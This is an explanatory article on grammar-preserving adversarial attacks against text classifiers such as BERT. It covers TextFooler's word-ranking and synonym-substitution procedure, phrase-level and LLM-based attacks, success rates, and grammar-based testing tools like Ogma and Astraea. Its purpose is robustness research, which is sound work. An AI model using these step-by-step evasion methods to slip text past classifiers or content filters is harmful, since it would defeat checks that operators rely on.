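# Syntax-preserving adversarial text: attacking language models with grammatical input

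## What is a grammatical adversarial text, and why keep the grammar?

An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered to make a language model err, while the correct answer, as humans see it, stays the same. The alteration may be a misspelling, a synonym, a new phrase or a paraphrase of the whole text. Syntax-preserving adversarial texts keep the grammar of the original. The attacker replaces a word or phrase with another that can fill the same place in the sentence, often using a parse tree, a diagram of how the words fit together, as a guide. Researchers use such texts mainly to find weaknesses in a model. They developed most of the methods between 2018 and 2022 and tested them on classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few classes. These classifiers were usually built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

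### One review, four attacks

A Yelp restaurant review begins "The quality of the food has really plummeted over the past year" and complains that the clam chowder has become watery and gross. Its correct label is negative. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran four attack programs on this review in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, and each program found a version that a BERT classifier labels positive.

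TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, replaced "plummeted" with "engulfed". The result is ungrammatical because "engulf" is a transitive verb and the sentence gives it no object. CLARE, which takes its replacements from a language model, used "soared". That is grammatical, but the sentence now praises the food. MAYA, which paraphrases phrases as well as swapping words, produced "has really last year was a big one for the fall", which contains recognizable pieces of English but is not a sentence. PLAT, the phrase-level attack that Lei and colleagues propose, produced "has also somewhat plummeted", which is milder than the original but still a complaint.

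The classifier in this experiment is the victim model, the model under attack or test. F denotes the victim model, x the original text and y its correct label. The attack starts from a text with F(x) = y and searches for an altered text x′ with F(x′) ≠ y. Lei and colleagues count x′ as a valid adversarial example only if humans also still judge it to be y. A program can check the inequality at once, but checking the human judgement requires human readers or an automatic stand-in. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the victim model's answer becomes wrong, depends only on the inequality. On 1,000 Yelp reviews, the four attacks reached success rates between 94.5% and 98.4%. A version with "engulfed" or "soared" counts the same in these rates as one with "somewhat plummeted".

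Three further terms describe the altered text. Grammaticality is whether the text follows the rules of the language, regardless of its meaning, so "soared" passes and "engulfed" fails. Fluency is the degree to which a text reads naturally. Validity is whether humans would still give the altered text the original answer. In a classification task, the answer is a class, so validity amounts to label preservation.

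The example also shows that these properties can be hard to judge in practice. CLARE's change reverses the meaning of the first sentence, but the remark about the watery chowder still follows it. Some readers would call the whole review negative, while others would call it mixed or confused. The original review already contained grammatical errors, including "use to love", "coming her" and "not its watery". In most experiments, keeping the grammar therefore means adding no new errors. Lei and colleagues measured this with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, and counted only the errors the attack introduced.

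### Categories, constituents and parse trees

A syntactic category is a class of words or phrases that can replace one another without making a sentence ungrammatical. For single words, the category is the part of speech, which is labelled with a part-of-speech tag. Tags usually make finer distinctions than noun, verb and adjective. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-corrected parse trees, has one tag for the base form of a verb ("arrive") and another for the past tense ("was"). In the review, "plummeted", "engulfed" and "soared" are all past participles, so they have the same tag, which doesn't show that "engulf" needs an object and the other two verbs don't.

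Groups of words have categories too. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, define a constituent as a group of words that can behave as a single unit. Their evidence is where such groups can appear. The noun phrases "three parties from Brooklyn" and "they" can both come before a verb such as "arrive", but "from" on its own cannot. Similarly, "it" can replace "the quality of the food" in the review, but no single word can replace "the food has really", because those four words do not form a unit.

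Rules say how constituents combine. The most general one for English is S → NP VP: a sentence (S) can consist of a noun phrase (NP) followed by a verb phrase (VP). A constituency tree records which rules apply where, and so shows how the words group into nested, labelled phrases. For the shortened sentence "The quality of the food plummeted" the tree has S at the top and two branches below it. One branch is the noun phrase "the quality of the food", the other the verb phrase "plummeted". The noun phrase divides again, into the smaller noun phrase "the quality" and the prepositional phrase (PP) "of the food", which consists of the preposition "of" and one more noun phrase, "the food". At the bottom, each of these small noun phrases splits into a determiner (Det) and a noun. Linguists write the whole tree on one line with brackets:

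`(S (NP (NP (Det the) (Noun quality)) (PP (Prep of) (NP (Det the) (Noun food)))) (VP (Verb plummeted)))`

An attacker can swap any of the three noun phrases in this tree, either the long one or one of the two short ones inside it. Replacing "the quality" with "the price" leaves every label in the tree unchanged. The result, "The price of the food plummeted", is good English, and most diners would consider it good news.

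A dependency tree shows the same sentence without phrases, linking each word to the word it depends on. "Plummeted" is the root and depends on nothing. "Quality" depends on "plummeted" as its subject, and "food" depends on "quality". Each "the" depends on its noun, as does "of" in one common convention. This makes relations between distant words easy to find. The verb has to agree with "quality" even though "food" is next to it, and the tree links the verb directly to "quality".

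Both kinds of tree come from a parser, a program that assigns a structure to a sentence, often by choosing among several possible ones. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", which has two possible trees. The phrase "in my pajamas" can belong to the noun phrase, so that the elephant is wearing the pajamas, or to the verb phrase, so that the hunter is. An attack that uses the tree to cut out phrases therefore depends on which reading the parser chose. The trees also rely on a formal grammar, which counts a string as grammatical only if its rules can produce it. Jurafsky and Martin call this a very simplified model of natural language, because whether a sentence is grammatical often depends on context.

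### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

Fluency has no rules to check it against, so researchers usually estimate it with a language model. A language model gives each token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability in view of the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number that measures how surprising the text is to the model. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N,

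perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001. Raising this to the power −1/4 gives the fourth root of 1/0.0001, or 10,000, which is 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from ten equally likely candidates. Lower values mean a more predictable text. The root corrects for length, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every additional token and would otherwise make long texts seem less predictable than short ones.

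One strange word can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If an attack replaces the third token, which had a probability of 0.05, with one that has a probability of 0.0005, and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 0.000001 and the perplexity rises to about 32. In a real text, the later probabilities would also change because they depend on the words before them.

Lei and colleagues computed perplexity with the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The original Yelp reviews had an average perplexity of 51.5, compared with 56.8 for PLAT's successful outputs and 101.1 for TextFooler's. These numbers are meaningful only in comparison with others from the same language model, since another model would give the same texts different probabilities. The perplexity of an altered review is calculated without the original text or its label, so a low value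 doesn't show whether the review is still a complaint. CLARE's sentence, for example, would probably have a low perplexity because "soared" is an ordinary verb to use with "quality".

### Reasons for keeping the grammar

The need for rules of this kind is specific to text. An attacker on an image classifier can change the pixels so slightly that the altered image looks the same as the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that text has no clear equivalent, because two different sequences of words are never entirely indistinguishable. Attacks on text therefore need another standard for what counts as a fair change, and grammaticality is one candidate.

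The main argument for keeping the grammar comes from the definition of an adversarial text. The victim model errs only if there is a correct answer, which is the one humans would give. When a sentence is garbled, readers may disagree about the label or decline to give one, and then the model's output is neither right nor wrong. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), who designed the robustness toolkit *TextFlint*, treat linguistic acceptability as a condition for the whole evaluation, which they say will not persuade anyone if people find the generated sentences unacceptable.

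Broken text is also easy to catch. Early attacks misspelled words, and Lei and colleagues note that spell-checkers easily defend against them. A grammar checker or a limit on perplexity can similarly catch sentences that no fluent writer would produce. The toolkit built by Gui and colleagues screens its own output with automatic checks of this sort, including GPT-2 perplexity, the proportion of replaced words and the edit distance from the original. The operator of a classifier could run the same checks on incoming text. An attacker may also need to satisfy human readers. In an example from Morris and colleagues, someone who alters a plagiarized paper to get it past a plagiarism checker still has to hand in a paper that reads correctly.

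The remaining reason to keep the grammar is that developers want to know how a model will behave on the inputs people actually send, and failures on sentences with errors that people rarely make are weak evidence of that. Morris and colleagues found such errors in the outputs of synonym attacks, including "a grates, lanky flick" in a film review. Very few of a model's future inputs will resemble that phrase. This isn't a reason to avoid all ungrammatical tests, because people send plenty of ungrammatical text, the Yelp review included. TextFlint, for example, offers transformations that imitate typing errors and the mistakes of text-recognition software, and these are reasonable tests.

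### Four constraints on an attack

Grammaticality is only one of the constraints that an attacker might accept. Morris and colleagues describe any attack on a text model by a goal function and a set of constraints. The goal function determines whether the attack has reached its aim, which may be any wrong answer or a particular one. The constraints determine which alterations are admissible, and the pair of original and altered text either satisfies or violates each one. An attack succeeds when it reaches the goal and violates none of the constraints. This criterion is stricter than the attack success rate defined above, which does not depend on whether the altered text is valid. Two published rates are comparable only if the attacks were held to the same constraints.

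They sort the constraints into four groups and illustrate each by altering the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it demands | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The altered text means the same as the original | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The altered text is no less grammatical | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
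| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters or word sequences | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect that someone has modified the text | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

A text can violate one constraint while satisfying others. The version with "compares" contains a grammatical error but is still easy to understand. "Winter's" differs from "summer's" in four letters, so a limit on edit distance (the number of single-character changes between two texts) might well allow it, though it changes the meaning. "Gonna" preserves the meaning and follows the rules of informal English, but it did not exist in Shakespeare's day and would surprise a reader of the sonnets.

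The constraint on meaning is meant to keep the correct label unchanged, and it usually does. Morris and colleagues give an exception in which the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, so replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In the PLAT version of the Yelp review, the label stays the same even though "somewhat plummeted" does not mean the same as "really plummeted". Preserving the meaning and preserving the label are therefore separate conditions, and an experiment has to measure both to show that both hold.

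The right constraints depend on the attacker's situation. A limit on character overlap is useful when the attacker is willing to misspell words. A sentence that would raise no suspicion in a kindergartner's homework could look very odd in an academic paper. The non-suspicion constraint doesn't apply to a pirated PDF, because the person downloading it knows the uploader has tampered with the file and doesn't mind as long as the content is there. Swapping phrases of the same category is a way to enforce the grammaticality constraint during the search for an altered text, but the constraint on meaning requires other methods. The change in a successful attack can be very small. In one example from Morris and colleagues, the victim model correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labels it positive when "film" becomes "films".

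### Grammatical nonsense

Linguists distinguished grammar from meaning long before anyone attacked a classifier. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any English speaker recognizes that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read the first aloud with normal sentence intonation, but give each word of the second its own falling tone, as in a list of unrelated items. They also learn and remember the first more easily. Chomsky concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean the same as "meaningful".

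Chomsky also concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically likely". A speaker may never have encountered "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but still knows at once that only "whale" is grammatical there. Presumably neither of his two strings had ever occurred in English, so he expected any statistical model to reject both for the same reason. This part of his argument has held up less well, because a model that generalizes from similar words and word sequences can assign the reversed string a much lower probability than the other. That is why perplexity can serve as a rough sign of ungrammatical text. It is only a rough sign because a model can assign a rare but correct sentence a lower probability than a common mistake.

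The first conclusion matters more for syntax-preserving attacks. The sentence "Weary older guests sleep wonderfully" could appear in a favourable hotel review. Replacing every word except "sleep" turns it into Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Each new word has the same part of speech as the one it replaces, and the constituency tree keeps its shape and all its labels. A sentiment classifier will still label the new sentence positive or negative, but neither label can be called an error because there is no human judgement to compare it with.

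## How far does matching the part of speech keep a sentence grammatical?

The simplest attacks that aim for grammatical output replace single words and accept a new word only if it has the same part-of-speech tag as the old one. This rule is useful because a noun usually fits where another noun stood, but it sometimes fails, as it did with "engulfed" in the Yelp review. How often it fails depends largely on how fine-grained the tags are and where the attack gets its new words.

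### The substitution procedure

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for attackers who cannot look inside the victim model but can send it texts and read its predictions and confidence scores. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla language models, still describes TextFooler as a standard baseline. The attack runs as follows:

1. It deletes each word of the text in turn and notes how far the score of the correct label falls. It sorts the words by this drop and leaves out stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing those tends to break the grammar.
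2. For the first word on the list, it looks up as many as 50 words with a similar meaning.
3. It discards every candidate whose part-of-speech tag differs from that of the original word.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and turns the old and new sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A semantic similarity filter rejects the candidate if the two embeddings lie too far apart.
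5. It sends the surviving versions to the victim model. If any of them changes the prediction, the attack picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and returns to step 2 with the next word.

The ranking in step 1 has a simple formula. If F_y(x) is the score that the victim model gives the correct label y, the importance of a word w is

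I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w).

If deleting a word changes the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was watery" a score of 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive. Without "soup" the negative score is 0.88, so "soup" has an importance of 0.02. Without "watery" the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, so "watery" has an importance of (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00. TextFooler therefore starts with "watery". If substituting "thin" lowers the negative score to 0.70 and substituting "diluted" lowers it to 0.55, neither changes the prediction, so the attack keeps "diluted" and moves on to "soup".

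In 2019 this was enough for TextFooler to cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% by replacing 13.9% of the words. Most of the effect depends on choosing which words to replace. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

They also had people rate the grammar of original and altered texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for film reviews fell only from 4.22 before the attack to 4.01 after it, but an average can hide a minority of badly broken sentences. Morris and colleagues also object that the raters never had to say whether the attack had introduced an error. When they ran LanguageTool on both versions of each text, it found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's outputs.

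### Where the candidates come from

The oldest source of substitute words is a thesaurus, usually WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. TextFooler uses word embeddings instead. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" is near "bad" as well as "fine". TextFooler uses embeddings produced by a method called counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Different forms of the same word can still be neighbours, and in one of Jin and colleagues' examples "their computer animated faces are very expressive" became "their computer animated face are very affective".

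A thesaurus or a table of word embeddings gives the same list of substitutes for a word whatever the sentence. Attacks built on masked language models take the context into account. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so an attacker can hide a word and take the most likely predictions as candidates, a technique known as infilling. BAE and BERT-Attack, both from 2020, work this way. CLARE, from the same year, can also insert a word or merge two neighbouring ones, and a rule about matching part-of-speech tags does not readily apply to those changes. Using context seems to help with grammar. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler.

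Infilling has the opposite weakness to a thesaurus, because its guesses have to suit the gap but need not resemble the original word. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows BAE turning "this silly film" into "this wonderful film". BAE can also break the grammar, as when it changed "I love sci-fi and am willing to put up with a lot" to "Me enjoys sci-fi and am hard to put up with a lot".

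Wang and colleagues' own attack, LLM-Attack, gets its candidates from a large language model, ChatGLM-Pro. The prompt contains the sentence, the word to replace, and an instruction to return synonyms that preserve the sentence's meaning, syntax and grammar. The model returns 15 synonyms in order of similarity. The attack keeps the tag filter and never changes a pronoun. It also never changes a word inside a name, because BAE had turned the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" into "Stupid Teenagers I Died".

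To make the comparison fair, they ran each of the two older attacks with its original rules and again with LLM-Attack's. The victim model was BERT, and they used 500 texts from each dataset. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Short film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original rules | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's rules | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
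| BAE, original rules | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, LLM-Attack's rules | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under the same rules, the large language model's candidates fooled BERT more often than BAE's did, but less often than TextFooler's. They also read much better. Two evaluators suspected a computer had altered the text in 13.0% of their judgements on LLM-Attack's outputs, 39.1% on BAE's and 56.5% on TextFooler's. The sample was probably small, since all the percentages in this comparison fit a total of 92 judgements per attack, or 46 texts for each evaluator. The gap is still informative because all three attacks had passed the same tag filter, so the difference came from the source of the candidates.

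### Errors that a matching tag allows

Replacing "eat" with "dine" in "They eat fish" makes the sentence ungrammatical, even though the Penn Treebank gives both verbs the same tag here, the one for present-tense verbs that are not third person singular. Their meanings are also close, so an attack that draws on a thesaurus or an embedding could easily make the swap. The verbs differ in transitivity. "Eat" can take an object directly, while "dine" needs a preposition, as in "They dine on fish", and an attack that swaps one word for one word can't add the preposition.

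Linguists use the same swap to make sentences ungrammatical on purpose. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests whether language models have learned which verbs take objects. Each test pair has a correct sentence and a copy in which only the verb's stem is changed, putting a transitive verb where an intransitive one belongs or the reverse. Both kinds of pair were difficult for the models.

Splitting the verb tag into "transitive" and "intransitive" would rule out "dine fish" but leave other errors. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) describes an experiment that needed verbs that could be swapped freely. The experimenters removed the strictly intransitive verbs by hand, which left 336, but they still had to drop 64 sentence frames that most of these verbs did not fit. "Shows that …" was one of these frames, because few transitive verbs can be followed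 by a clause starting with "that".

The tag doesn't record other properties either. In each row below, the replacement has the same Penn Treebank tag as the original word.

| Property | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "The soup was cold" | "The soup were cold" |
| Case | "I love sci-fi" | "Me love sci-fi" |
| Countability | "an interesting fact" | "an interesting information" |
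| Fixed expression | "had to do battle" | "had to do struggle" |
| Word sense | "a windpipe cell" | "a windpipe cubicle" |

The row on countability follows from the Penn Treebank's use of a single tag for singular and mass nouns. The last row is grammatical, but "cubicle" is a synonym for a different sense of "cell".

A synonym for the wrong sense of a word can also break the grammar. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Jin and colleagues attribute the error to ambiguity, because "testify" is close to "show" only in the sense of proving something. A verb often takes different objects in different senses, so a synonym for the wrong sense may not fit the rest of the sentence. Here the new verb also lacks the "-s" ending needed to agree with "One man".

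### Coarse tags and fine tags

That lost ending is a different kind of failure, because the Penn Treebank tags do distinguish "shows" from "testify", but many attacks use a simpler set of tags. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit that reimplements published attacks, has a tag filter adapted from TextFooler's code. By default, the filter uses a universal tag set with one tag for all verbs and one for all nouns, so "compare" may become "compares".

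By default, the filter also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. A user asked about this on TextFooler's GitHub *Issues* page in September 2020. The noun-verb exception may explain one of the errors that Jin and colleagues report, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They attribute the error to the fact that "biking" can be either a noun or a verb.

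Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool to count the resulting errors in 3,115 altered texts and their originals. Errors like "want to knew", where "to" requires the base form of the verb, rose from 2 to 123. Errors like "i can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and those like "they does" from 7 to 78. A filter that used Penn Treebank tags and assigned them correctly would reject all three examples. Much of the measured increase in errors therefore comes from the coarse tags, and an attacker could avoid it without deeper knowledge of grammar.

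These counts combine TextFooler with GeneticAttack, an older synonym attack. TextAttack does not list a part-of-speech filter among GeneticAttack's constraints, yet GeneticAttack did less harm to the grammar. On IMDB reviews, LanguageTool found added errors in 32% of GeneticAttack's outputs and 52.8% of TextFooler's. GeneticAttack screens candidates by a language model's perplexity and requires closer synonyms, and either could explain the difference. So could the different victim models.

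An attacker can also run a grammar checker during the search. Morris and colleagues added LanguageTool to TextFooler and made both similarity thresholds much stricter, which reduced the success rate against BERT on short film reviews from 86.6% to 10.6%. The grammar checker contributed very little to the drop. Removing only the checker raised the rate to 11.6%, while removing only the word-similarity threshold raised it to 52.9%. When candidates have to be very close synonyms, few ungrammatical ones seem to remain for the checker to reject.

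Grammar checkers miss some errors. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) describes a test that put verbs in news articles into the wrong form, for instance by changing past-tense verbs to "-ing" forms. LanguageTool found no errors in the six samples the paper prints, although all the altered sentences are plainly ungrammatical. The counts above are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

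### Parse trees before and after the swap

Parsing a sentence before and after a substitution is another way to check it. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, did this for three methods that replace up to three words per sentence. The first takes synonyms from WordNet and aims to leave every part-of-speech tag unchanged. The second uses words that GPT-2 predicts from the context, and the third uses random English words. The distance between two dependency trees is the smallest number of nodes that must be added or deleted to turn one into the other. The published values appear to be edits per word, since a 19-word sentence has a distance of 0.157, which is about 3/19.

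On six collections of English sentences, the WordNet method left the trees almost unchanged, while the other two altered them noticeably. The design favours this outcome, because the method generates several versions of each sentence and selects for those that change more words while altering the tree less. It never compares the tags, and relies on WordNet to supply words of the right part of speech. This sometimes fails, as when "Environment Canada spokeswoman" became "surround Canada spokeswoman".

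A distance of zero means only that the parser, Stanza, produced the same tree for both sentences. "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle" has a distance of zero from the original sentence about a windpipe cell. "They dine fish" might well score zero too, because a parser can attach "fish" to "dine" as its object, just as it does with "eat".

La Malfa and colleagues then examined how language models represent syntax internally. They used probes, small networks trained to predict one property of a sentence from the numbers inside a model. One probe reconstructs the links of the dependency tree, and another identifies its root. They tested BERT, its later variant RoBERTa, and two older sets of word embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe. For each sentence, they tried several altered versions and recorded the largest drop in performance.

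Replacing up to two words with the WordNet method reduced the share of links recovered from BERT's last layer by 16 percentage points and the root probe's score by 50. The drops were 28 and 61 points at BERT's ninth layer from the end, and 24 and 44 points for GloVe, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. GPT-2's replacements disturbed the trees more but caused only slightly larger drops at BERT's last layer, of 18 and 55 points.

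La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of syntax are brittle. The drops are large, but two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion. First, recording the worst version of each sentence favours cases like "surround Canada", in which the structure has changed and a different answer from the probe is not a mistake. The average tree distance is not very informative about these cases. Second, the probes were large, with around ten million parameters each, and may have overfitted their training sentences, in which case some of the brittleness comes from the probes. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They repeated the experiments with simpler, linear probes and released the results with their code.

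### Word-level attacks in 2025

Recent attacks keep the basic procedure but change individual steps. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) chooses the words to replace with LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, and takes synonyms from WordNet. Moreno Muñoz, Ureñ-López and Martínez Cámara (2025), in *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, also select words with explainability methods, but use a small language model to supply synonyms that suit the context. They find that pretrained English language models remain vulnerable to such minimal changes. They propose a score for comparing attacks that combines effectiveness with the number of modifications, so it penalizes an ungrammatical substitution no more than a grammatical one.

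In *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations*, Brucker describes tests of SCALA, another synonym attack from 2025, on conventional language-processing models and newer large language models fine-tuned for a task. Brucker, one of SCALA's designers, reports that it changed fewer words and produced fewer grammatical errors than the attacks it was compared with, and that the fine-tuned large models were still vulnerable. SCALA doesn't guarantee grammatical sentences, since a synonym can pass every filter and still need a preposition that the sentence doesn't have.

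## What does swapping phrases of the same category guarantee?

An attack that replaces whole phrases can exchange "eat fish" for "dine on fish", because both are verb phrases, and so add the preposition that "dine" needs. For a formal grammar, one can prove that swapping phrases of the same category keeps the sentence grammatical. English only partly meets the proof's assumptions, so for ordinary text the result is a good rule of thumb with known exceptions.

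### The proof

A context-free grammar consists of a set of words, a set of categories such as NP (noun phrase) and VP (verb phrase), a starting category, usually S, and a list of rules. Each rule replaces a single category with a sequence of categories and words. To build a sentence, one starts with S and applies rules until only words remain. The grammar's language is the set of all sentences one can build this way. The grammar is "context-free" because a rule for NP applies to every NP, whatever stands next to it.

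Let A ⇒* w mean that the rules can turn the category A into the string of words w. Suppose that a sentence contains a phrase w that came from A, with the words u before it and v after it. Then there is a way of building the sentence that passes through a stage where A still stands in the place of w:

S ⇒* u A v ⇒* u w v.

If the rules can also turn A into another phrase w′, the same first half leads to a different sentence:

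S ⇒* u A v ⇒* u w′ v.

So u w′ v is also in the language. The second half works for any u and v, because each rule replaces a category regardless of its neighbours.

### A grammar with 72 sentences

A very small grammar is enough to show what the proof covers. The vertical bar separates alternatives.

`S → NP VP`
`NP → Det N`
`VP → V NP`
`Det → a | the`
`N → judge | theory | lunch`
`V → ate | praised`

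Two articles and three nouns give six noun phrases. With two verbs, that makes 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 sentences, one of which is "the judge ate the lunch". Its subject came from NP, so replacing it with any of the other five noun phrases ("a judge", "the theory", "a theory", "the lunch" or "a lunch") gives a grammatical sentence. Of these five sentences, only "a judge ate the lunch" makes sense. If only judges can eat or praise, and only lunches can be eaten, 16 of the 72 sentences make sense.

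The verb phrase "ate the lunch" has eleven possible replacements, and seven of them make sense with a judge as the subject. One of these, "praised the lunch", gives a sensible sentence about a different event. If the task were to decide whether the judge had eaten, the correct answer would change. Swapping phrases of the same category therefore guarantees that the sentence stays grammatical, but not that it makes sense or keeps its label.

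The proof doesn't require the usual grammatical categories. A grammar writer could split the nouns into people, ideas and foods, allow only people as subjects, and allow only foods after "ate". This grammar would produce exactly the 16 sensible sentences, and every swap within a category would keep the sentence sensible. However, it would have more rules and allow less variety, and someone would have to sort the words by hand.

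### Tests from a hand-written grammar

The guarantee is exact when a program generates its own sentences, because it then has the true tree of each one. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, used this to test commercial services that assign topics to texts. Their program, Ogma, needs no training data and no collection of real texts. It works on two classifiers at a time:

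1. It generates a random sentence, such as "Mary saw my dog", and sends it to both classifiers. Each returns up to five topics.
2. It divides the number of topics that both classifiers returned by the number that at least one of them returned. This ratio is called the Jaccard index. If it is below a chosen threshold, the sentence counts as an error.
3. It picks a word at random, finds the grammar rule that produced it, and substitutes another word from the same rule. "Mary saw my dog" might become "Bob saw my dog".
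4. If the old sentence was an error and the new one isn't, it returns to the old sentence. Otherwise it continues from the new one.

The thresholds in the main experiments ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and were mostly 0.15. If the two classifiers each return five topics and share one, the index is 1/9, or about 0.11, which counts as an error at a threshold of 0.15. If they share two, the index is 2/8, or 0.25, which doesn't count as an error.

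Step 3 makes only some of the swaps that the proof allows. If the grammar lists "Mary" directly under NP but puts "Frank" in an extra category below NP, Ogma never swaps the two names, although both are noun phrases. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay wanted small changes because they expected similar sentences to get similar results, so that finding one error would help find others in similar sentences.

This expectation held. The table shows the share of distinct sentences that counted as errors, averaged over six grammars. Each run had up to 2,000 steps.

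| Pair of classifiers | Ogma | Ogma without the return in step 4 | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosette and Aylien | 90% | 58% | 71% |
| uClassify and Aylien | 88% | 51% | 73% |
| Rosette and uClassify | 68% | 38% | 44% |

Without the step that returns to the old sentence, swapping words one at a time found fewer errors than generating a new random sentence each time. The headline result, that Ogma is up to 489% more effective than random testing, comes from a threshold of 0.05, where Ogma found 41 errors and random testing found 8. At thresholds of 0.45 and above, the two methods did about equally well because more than 90% of all sentences counted as errors.

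An error in this experiment is a case where two classifiers gave different answers, so at least one answer is presumably wrong. It is often hard to say which, because the sentences have no obvious topic. For "the monkey shot Bob", uClassify's top topic was hobbies and interests. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay consider this clearly wrong, and the developers agreed, explaining that their classifiers had too little training on texts of this type. But few readers could name the correct topic, so the sentence isn't an adversarial text, although it can expose odd behaviour.

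Udeshi and Chattopadhyay call all of Ogma's sentences valid because they conform to the grammar. They deliberately ignore meaning, partly so that the method also works for program code. Their grammars also accept some ungrammatical English. One puts "a" and "an" in the same category, which allows "Mary saw an dog". Another lets "went" take an object, as in "I went the lawn". Three of the six grammars allow a noun phrase in place of a verb, and one of them accepts "Irene James a cat". The proof holds for all of these strings because it concerns the language defined by the grammar, not English.

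Astraea, a later program from the same group, avoids both problems by choosing its categories more carefully (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020). It tests language software for unfair treatment of people by generating pairs of sentences that differ only in a phrase that should not affect the answer, such as an occupation, a religion or a name. Google's sentiment service scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" at +0.6. Both sentences express the same emotion, so a tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct score.

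Astraea's grammars have separate categories for occupations, religions and names, and treat chunks such as "was passing by" and "the document was signed" as single units. This is the same method as splitting the nouns into persons, ideas and foods. The four grammars average about 23 rules and 130 words or fixed phrases each. A graduate student wrote the first in 30 to 45 minutes, using sentence patterns from earlier fairness studies.

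Soremekun and colleagues tested 18 systems that judge sentiment, predict a hidden word, or work out which person a pronoun refers to. About 18% of the tests (102,536 of 573,200) revealed a violation. The rate was 13% when Astraea chose its words at random and 23% when it favoured words that had already caused many violations. One such word was "CEO", which the system NeuralCoref linked to "he" but not to "she" in 98% of the sentences that contained it.

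The total depends partly on how one counts violations. In the hidden-word task, a violation occurs when the model's confidence in "his" or "her" differs between two occupations by more than a threshold. Soremekun and colleagues ran this test at six thresholds and added up the results. The violation rate was 56% at the lowest threshold and 12% at the highest, and the six runs together accounted for 39,205 of the violations. Without these runs, the overall rate is 14.5%.

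They also ran the generated sentences through Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, which gave an average score of 97.4 out of 100. Many of the alerts were about American spelling, such as "laborer". Others flagged real mistakes, including "feel" instead of "feels" and "The The Paralegal". A mistake in a hand-written grammar can recur in every sentence that uses the faulty rule, but correcting the rule fixes all of those sentences.

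### Why the guarantee weakens for English

For ordinary text, the proof would need a grammar that generates every English sentence and nothing else, and the correct parse tree for each sentence. In practice, an attacker has a parser's best guess at the tree and category labels designed for describing sentences rather than for swapping their parts.

Agreement can fail with phrases just as it does with single words. Replacing "the judge" with "the judges" can give "The judges was late". A grammar can prevent this by having separate categories for singular and plural noun phrases, but each further distinction multiplies the number of categories. Number, case and person together give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 kinds of noun phrase. The Penn Treebank's phrase labels make none of these distinctions.

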